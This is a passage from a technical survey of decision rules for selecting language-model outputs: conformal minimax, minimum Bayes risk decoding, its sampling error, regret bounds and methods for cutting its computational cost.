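Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) combine such sets with minimax selection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Their decision maker wants the highest utility that a choice will reach with probability at least 1 − α, known in finance as the *value at risk*. If the right answer is in the set, the chosen candidate's utility is at least as high as its lowest utility across the answers in the set. If the set contains the right answer 95% of the time, the candidate therefore reaches that minimum at least 95% of the time.

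They also prove that the best choice by value at risk is always the minimax choice for some suitable set, so working with sets does not exclude it. In the meeting example with α = 0.30, the set can leave out silence, and B guarantees 0.6. With α = 0.05, any large enough set includes silence, and the best guarantee is 0.45, from E.

One test used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. Choosing by expected utility gave the highest average utility but recommended no action for over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α at 2%, the risk-averse rule cut this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the rule with α at 5% removed three quarters of the recommendations of films the user rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%.

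The X-ray result may be due more to the utilities than to averaging. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, the utility table in that test gives doing nothing a higher expected utility than further testing until the chance of COVID-19 reaches about 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repeated the test with losses ten times as high for the serious mistakes, which lowers the threshold to about 6%.

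Wang and Dobriban's main criticism is that the rule of Kiyani and colleagues ignores everything outside the set. They minimise the worst expected loss that is compatible with the set's guarantee. If *I* is a candidate's worst loss inside the set and *O* its worst loss outside, this is

*I* + α · max(*O* − *I*, 0).

Suppose α is 0.05 and the set contains only B, C and D. The loss of B is 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.43, and the loss of E is 0.55. But if B would reveal a confidential meeting when silence was right, with a loss of 10, its total rises to 0.88 and E becomes the better choice. Pure minimax over the set would still choose B. In the X-ray test with higher losses, the pure rule's results got much worse as α increased, while those of Wang and Dobriban's rule stayed stable.

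Another remedy is the *conditional value at risk*, the average utility over the worst α of cases. With α = 0.30, B's value at risk is 0.6 but its conditional value at risk is 0, because silence makes up all of the worst 30%. Simeone shows that this measure equals the lowest expected utility over all distributions that multiply no reference's probability by more than 1/α, so it is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

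Average guarantees can also hide failures concentrated in one type of decision, such as withholding treatment from a patient. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore looks for guarantees that hold for each chosen action separately.

### A comparison on tutoring and peer review

Daheim and Gurevych compared averaging with minimax on text from language models. In their experiments, the uncertain state is a category rather than a text. For a maths tutor, it is the right teaching strategy: focusing the student on a step, probing with a question, making a generic remark or telling the answer. For a review of a scientific paper, it is the score the paper deserves. The utility was Qwen3-14B, a language model that rated each candidate's quality and its fit with each possible state. Averaging weighted these ratings by the predicted probability of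 each state, while minimax used the lowest rating across the states in a conformal set with α = 0.05.

In the tutoring test, a model trained to tutor wrote 32 candidate responses for each of 3,100 dialogue turns. A separate reward model compared the chosen responses with random samples and with human teachers' responses.

| Method | Mean reward | Wins against a random sample | Wins against the human response |
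|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Expected utility, all strategies | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Expected utility, conformal set only | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.2% |
| Minimax over the conformal set | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

Minimax did worse than choosing at random. The strategy predictor was right only 47.3% of the time, so the sets had to include about three of the four strategies on average. Generic remarks and telling the answer were in the set more than half the time. These strategies usually had the lowest ratings, so minimax chose the response that suited them best, however unlikely they were. Unlike choosing E, which is acceptable against every reference, this meant giving up good responses to do slightly better under a strategy that good teachers would avoid.

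For reviews, Daheim and Gurevych used three models and two collections of papers. Another reward model scored the reviews on whether they were actionable, verifiable, helpful and grounded in the paper. Averaging scored higher in 17 of the 24 resulting comparisons and minimax in six, with one tie. Five of minimax's six wins were on verifiability or grounding, and the other was on helpfulness. Its largest lead was 0.08 points, for the verifiability of Qwen3's reviews (2.96 against 2.88), while averaging led by up to 0.25. Averaging beat random sampling in all 24 comparisons, but minimax scored lower than random sampling in three.

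Daheim and Gurevych also varied the number of candidate reviews from 16 to 192. More candidates improved averaging on every criterion but seemed to make minimax worse. They suspect that the sets were too wide. Errors in the judge's ratings may have contributed, since minimax relies on one rating per candidate and a larger pool is more likely to include a bad review with a misleadingly high rating.

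These results are evidence against using minimax with a weak predictor, but they don't settle which rule gives people better tutoring or reviews. Models supplied both the utility and the evaluation, and the students in the tutoring data were simulated. Daheim and Gurevych think averaging may have gained most on actionability because the judge's instructions for reviews named it first. The review evaluator scored only the weaknesses each review listed, not the strengths.

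The sets also had a weaker guarantee for reviews than the 5% error rate suggests. Conformal prediction normally assumes one right answer, but reviewers often give the same paper different scores. Where several scores were available, Daheim and Gurevych used a version that calibrates on all of them. This version guarantees 90% coverage instead of 95%, though actual coverage is often close to 95%.

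Comparing the rules by mean reward also favours the one that maximises an average. Someone who chooses minimax accepts a lower average to get fewer very bad outputs, so a fair test would also compare the worst few per cent of responses under each rule.

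## Computing the choice from samples

The meeting example has only four possible references, so we can work out every expected utility exactly. A real model can produce far too many texts to list. Systems therefore estimate expected utilities from random samples, in five steps:

1. Collect *N* candidates.
2. Draw *S* pseudo-references at random from the reference distribution.
3. Calculate the utility of every candidate against every pseudo-reference, which fills a table with *N* rows and *S* columns.
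4. Average each row.
5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

A plain average is enough because probable references appear more often among the samples. For any candidate picked in advance, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true expected utility, even if *S* is small. The formulas that Tomov and colleagues use for labels and sets avoid the table and take time proportional to the number of samples.

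### Separating the search from the scoring

Systems typically use the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, as Sakai and colleagues note, which saves generating a second set. Each candidate is then also compared with itself, which makes its average utility slightly too high. Leaving out these self-comparisons wouldn't change the ranking as long as every text has the same utility against itself.

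The candidates need to include at least one very good output, from any source. The pseudo-references need to represent the whole distribution, including its less probable parts. Suppose beam search supplies the three most probable replies in the meeting example, and the system uses them as equally weighted references. B and C then tie at 0.60, because the missing reply, D, was the only reason to prefer B.

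Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, studied the choice of candidates and the choice of references separately, translating between English and German, Romanian or Nepali. Beam search outputs and nucleus samples gave biased estimates of expected utility when used as references, while 1,000 unmodified samples gave accurate ones. As candidates, most beam search outputs and nucleus samples had high expected utility, while unmodified samples ranged from very good to very bad. From English to Nepali, however, beam search produced many poor candidates.

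When the same samples served as both candidates and references, quality rose steadily on both BEER, the utility, and BLEU as the number of samples grew from 30 to 405. Widening a beam search, by contrast, often makes translations worse. With 405 samples, each sentence needs 405² = 164,025 utility calculations. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 references needs only 100,500, and it gave higher BEER scores for every language pair. However, results got noticeably worse and less stable with very few references.

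Random candidates will almost never include the best possible text, but they work because a few dozen are likely to include one of the model's better outputs. The chance that at least one of *N* samples is among the best 10% of what the model produces is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which is about 96% for 30 samples. Reaching the best 1% about as reliably takes 300 samples.

### Sampling error in a close choice

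B's true expected utility is only 0.02 higher than C's, so an unlucky sample can reverse their order. B's utility minus C's is 0 if the reference is A, 0.2 if it is B, −0.2 if it is C and 0.1 if it is D. This difference has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.147. Averaging over *S* references divides the standard deviation by √*S*. C therefore ranks above B about 23% of the time with 30 references and 3% with 200, using a normal approximation.

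These figures assume the system scores both candidates against the same references. If it drew a separate set for each, the variance of the difference between their scores would be about 15 times larger (0.315 instead of 0.0216 per reference). C would then rank above B about 42% of the time with 30 references each, and 31% of the time with 200. Most of the variation in either reply's score comes from how many of the references are silence. With shared references, this variation affects B and C equally and cancels out.

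Baharav and Tse (2019), in *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving*, used the same idea to find the medoid of a large data set, the point with the smallest total distance to the others. In data on gene activity in single cells, they compared the spread of such differences under shared and independent reference points. For two example pairs of cells, sharing reduced the spread to 11% and 25% of its independent level, compared with 26% for B and C. Since the number of references needed grows with the square of the spread, reducing the spread to a quarter cuts the number needed by a factor of 16.

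Choosing C over B by mistake also adds little loss. The difference is 0.02, so a 23% chance of the mistake adds less than 0.005 on average. Staying silent (A) instead of sending B adds 0.27. With 30 references, A ranks above B about 4% of the time, which raises the average loss by as much as 0.011, more than twice the increase from choosing C. With 200 references, A almost never ranks above B, but C still sometimes does.

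Real translations show the same pattern. In Cheng and Vlachos (2023), *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, German-to-English MBR with COMET as the utility chose the same translation with 256 references as with 1,024 in 87% of cases. With chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, the figure was 75%. The 256 references came from the same 1,024, so agreement with a fresh set of 1,024 would probably be lower. Yet a faster method that agreed only 74% of the time under COMET scored 78.41, compared with 78.37 for the standard method. Many of the disagreements must have been between translations that COMET rates almost equally.

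### Why the winning estimate is too high

Although each candidate's estimate is unbiased, the winner's estimate is too high on average. A candidate is more likely to win when the sample happens to favour it, so the highest estimate tends to include an error in that candidate's favour. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens in any decision that takes unbiased but uncertain estimates at face value and chooses the best.

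Suppose three options are equally good, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. This excess shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors are then less likely to determine which estimate is highest. The original article understated the excess for unequal options. The corrected figures in *Correction to* (2007) are 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The excess grows as options are added, and with 100 equally good options it would be about 2.5 standard deviations.

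Shared references also reduce the error in the winner's estimate. If the choice is only between B and C, that estimate is too high by about 0.008 when both are compared with the same 30 references, and by about 0.040 when each is compared with its own 30.

The excess in the winning score matters only if the system uses that score for more than picking an output, for example to decide whether to abstain or to compare one input with another. The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on references that were not used to select it. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments that pull uncertain estimates towards a prior expectation. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and have the same prior, this lowers the winning score without changing the winner. Neither remedy removes a metric's bias towards certain candidates.

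### A bound on the total loss

Errors can come from the model's distribution and the metric as well as from sampling. A theorem by Ichihara and colleagues covers all three by bounding the *regret*, which is the difference in expected utility between the best output and the chosen one when people's answers are the references.

Let *H*(*c*) be a candidate's expected utility under the human distribution, *M*(*c*) its expected utility under the model's, and *Q*(*c*) the estimate from *n* samples. If *c*\* is the best output and *c*′ the one the system chooses, the regret is the sum of five differences:

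*H*(*c*\*) − *H*(*c*′) = [*H*(*c*\*) − *M*(*c*\*)] + [*M*(*c*\*) − *Q*(*c*\*)] + [*Q*(*c*\*) − *Q*(*c*′)] + [*Q*(*c*′) − *M*(*c*′)] + [*M*(*c*′) − *H*(*c*′)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, since *c*′ has the highest estimate. The second and fourth brackets are sampling errors, and the first and last come from the difference between the model and people. For utilities between 0 and 1, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

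regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/*n*) + (36/*n*)√(*d* ln *d*) + 2*W*.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which halves when the number of samples quadruples. The second term allows for the possibility that the chosen output scored highest partly by chance. It depends on *d*, the dimension of the vectors that represent the texts, because the theorem assumes that the utility of two texts is the inner product of their vectors.

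*W* is the *Wasserstein distance* between the human and model distributions. To turn one distribution into the other, we move probability between references. Each move adds the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two references, which is at least as large as the biggest difference in any candidate's utility between them. *W* is the smallest possible total. In the meeting example, moving 0.20 of the probability from B to C adds only 0.04, because no candidate's utility differs by more than 0.2 between those two references. Moving 0.20 from B to silence adds the full 0.20. *W* therefore grows little when a model confuses two similar wordings, but a lot when it is wrong about whether to reply. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce *W*.

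Errors in the metric add a further term, which more samples don't remove either. Ichihara and colleagues express this term using the distance between the vectors that the true utility and the metric assign to the same text. More simply, if the metric is never wrong by more than ε for any pair of texts, its errors add at most 2ε to the regret.

Ichihara and colleagues also replace *W* with a term that shrinks as the training set grows, by treating the model as a tally of human answers to the given input. They offer this treatment as an informal worst case, but most training sets contain only one answer to each input, so the number of training examples is a poor guide to the size of this term.

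### What the bound leaves open

The proof works only if *c*\* is one of the candidates. Otherwise *c*′ has the highest estimate only among the candidates, and the middle bracket can be positive. *c*\* is usually missing, since a few hundred samples will rarely include the best of all possible texts. They will never include an output like Goodman's fifth tree, which has zero probability under the model. The bound is safer when stated for the best available candidate, with the loss from a limited search treated separately.

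Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that the inner-product assumption excludes COMET and MetricX. A standard argument gives the same rate without that assumption for a fixed list of *K* candidates and a separate set of *n* random references. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within √(ln(2*K*/δ)/(2*n*)) of its true value under the model, so the chosen candidate's true value differs from the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. For 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, this difference is at most 0.41 with 100 references and 0.13 with 1,000.

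The published bound is much looser. With δ = 0.05 and only four dimensions, its first two terms add up to about 1.37 for 100 samples, although regret can't exceed 1. The second term also has the wrong factor, 36/*n*. It should be 36/√*n*, because the quantity behind it shrinks only as 1/√*n*, even for two candidates. The corrected bound still shrinks as 1/√*n* overall, but it is even looser.

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that MBR tends to approach its optimum faster than MAP. They compare the bound on MBR's regret with a similar bound for MAP, and calculate how many samples make the MBR bound smaller. Those sample sizes depend on the mistaken factor. A more basic problem is that these are upper bounds, so MBR's regret could be higher than MAP's even when its bound is lower.

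The two regrets also measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which rule gives better outputs. MBR's regret is a loss of utility, while MAP's is how much less probable its output is than the most probable human answer. If no human translation of a sentence has a probability above 0.001, MAP's regret can't exceed 0.001, however bad its translation is.

### Reducing the cost

If generating a text takes time *G* and calculating one utility takes time *U*, using *N* samples as both candidates and references takes about *N* · *G* + *N*² · *U*. Doubling the samples doubles the first term and quadruples the second. With 1,024 samples, the table of utilities has more than a million entries. Even a small table takes a lot of computation when a language model is the judge. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers per request, which requires 870 judgements, not counting self-comparisons.

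One way to save time is to narrow the candidates with a faster utility first. In the *coarse-to-fine* method of Eikema and Aziz, a simple word-overlap score against 50 references cuts 405 candidates to 50, and BEER then scores those against 100 references. On an English-to-German test set, this reduced selection time from 23,156 seconds to 726. It also scored 0.4 to 1.1 BEER points higher than a version that used a similar amount of computation to score all 405 candidates against 13 references. But generating the texts took another 8,066 seconds, and beam search took only 194 seconds in total.

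Pruning keeps the same utility but computes it fewer times for weak candidates. Cheng and Vlachos first score every candidate against a few references, eight in the case of COMET. They then draw 500 new sets from those references, with repetition allowed, and count how often each candidate does at least as well as the current leader. They drop any candidate that does so in 1% of the sets or fewer, double the number of references and repeat. These checks reuse utilities already in the table, so they add almost no computation. The new sets can contain only references already drawn, so the checks are less reliable when there are few references.

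For German to English, pruning reduced the number of COMET calculations per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831, with no change in the score. Pruned and standard MBR picked the same translation 85% of the time. Where they differed, bilingual readers preferred the standard choice in 48 cases and the pruned one in 42, with 35 ties.

*Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai and Ariu, 2024) removes the need to tune the pruning. It adapts Baharav and Tse's method for finding a medoid, the point with the smallest average distance to the others, because finding the candidate with the highest average utility is the same kind of problem. The user sets a total number of comparisons, and the method divides it about equally between rounds, dropping the worse half of the candidates after each. With 128 candidates and an eighth of the usual comparisons, the first round scores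 all 128 against two references, and the last scores the two remaining candidates against all 128.

In translation, summarisation and image captioning, this gave nearly the same scores as full MBR with a quarter to an eighth of the comparisons. In translation, it matched pruning even when Jinnai and Ariu gave pruning the best settings for the test data. The method's guarantee applies only to a version that discards earlier references after each round. The version they tested keeps them, which should make the estimates more accurate but complicates the proof. They found that adding candidates helped only if the number of comparisons was large enough.

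*Reference aggregation* removes the quadratic part altogether. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, average the references first and score each candidate once against the result. If the utility is an inner product of vectors *v*, the order makes no difference:

(1/*S*) Σ *v*(*c*) · *v*(*r*) = *v*(*c*) · [(1/*S*) Σ *v*(*r*)], summing over the sampled references *r*.

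For other utilities, aggregation can change the choice. Suppose the references are the numbers 0 and 10, and a candidate is useful only if it is within 2 of the reference. The average reference is 5, so a candidate of 5 matches the average perfectly but is useless against either reference. COMET turns each text into a vector but combines the vectors with a neural network, so averaging the reference vectors only approximates averaging the scores. BLEURT and MetricX process the candidate and reference together, so they have no separate reference vector to average.

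The table shows the time per sentence in seconds, with standard MBR before each arrow and the faster method after it. The score is COMET for pruning and BLEURT for aggregation. All the methods used COMET as the utility.

| Method | Scoring time | Total time | Beam search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, up to 256 references | 3.0 → 1.1 | 4.0 → 2.1 | 0.3 | 78.37 → 78.37 |
| Aggregation, 1,024 references | 23.1 → 1.1 | 27.9 → 5.9 | 0.2 | 74.93 → 74.67 |
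| Aggregation, then full MBR on the best 20 | 23.1 → 1.5 | 27.9 → 6.3 | 0.2 | 74.93 → 74.87 |

The tests used different hardware and data, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Pruning cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 17 but only halved the total time. COMET turns each text into a vector only once, however many comparisons follow, and that step took most of the remaining scoring time. Pruning should save more time with a metric that has to process every pair from scratch.

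Beam search scored 73.17 on BLEURT in the aggregation tests, so aggregation alone kept about 85% of MBR's gain over beam search. Rescoring the best 20 candidates recovered most of the rest. With chrF as the utility, aggregation barely changed the score but saved only 0.3 of 5.2 seconds, because chrF was already fast. Generating the 1,024 samples took 4.8 seconds whichever metric Vamvas and Sennrich used. Once scoring is this fast, any large further saving has to come from generating fewer samples or generating them faster.
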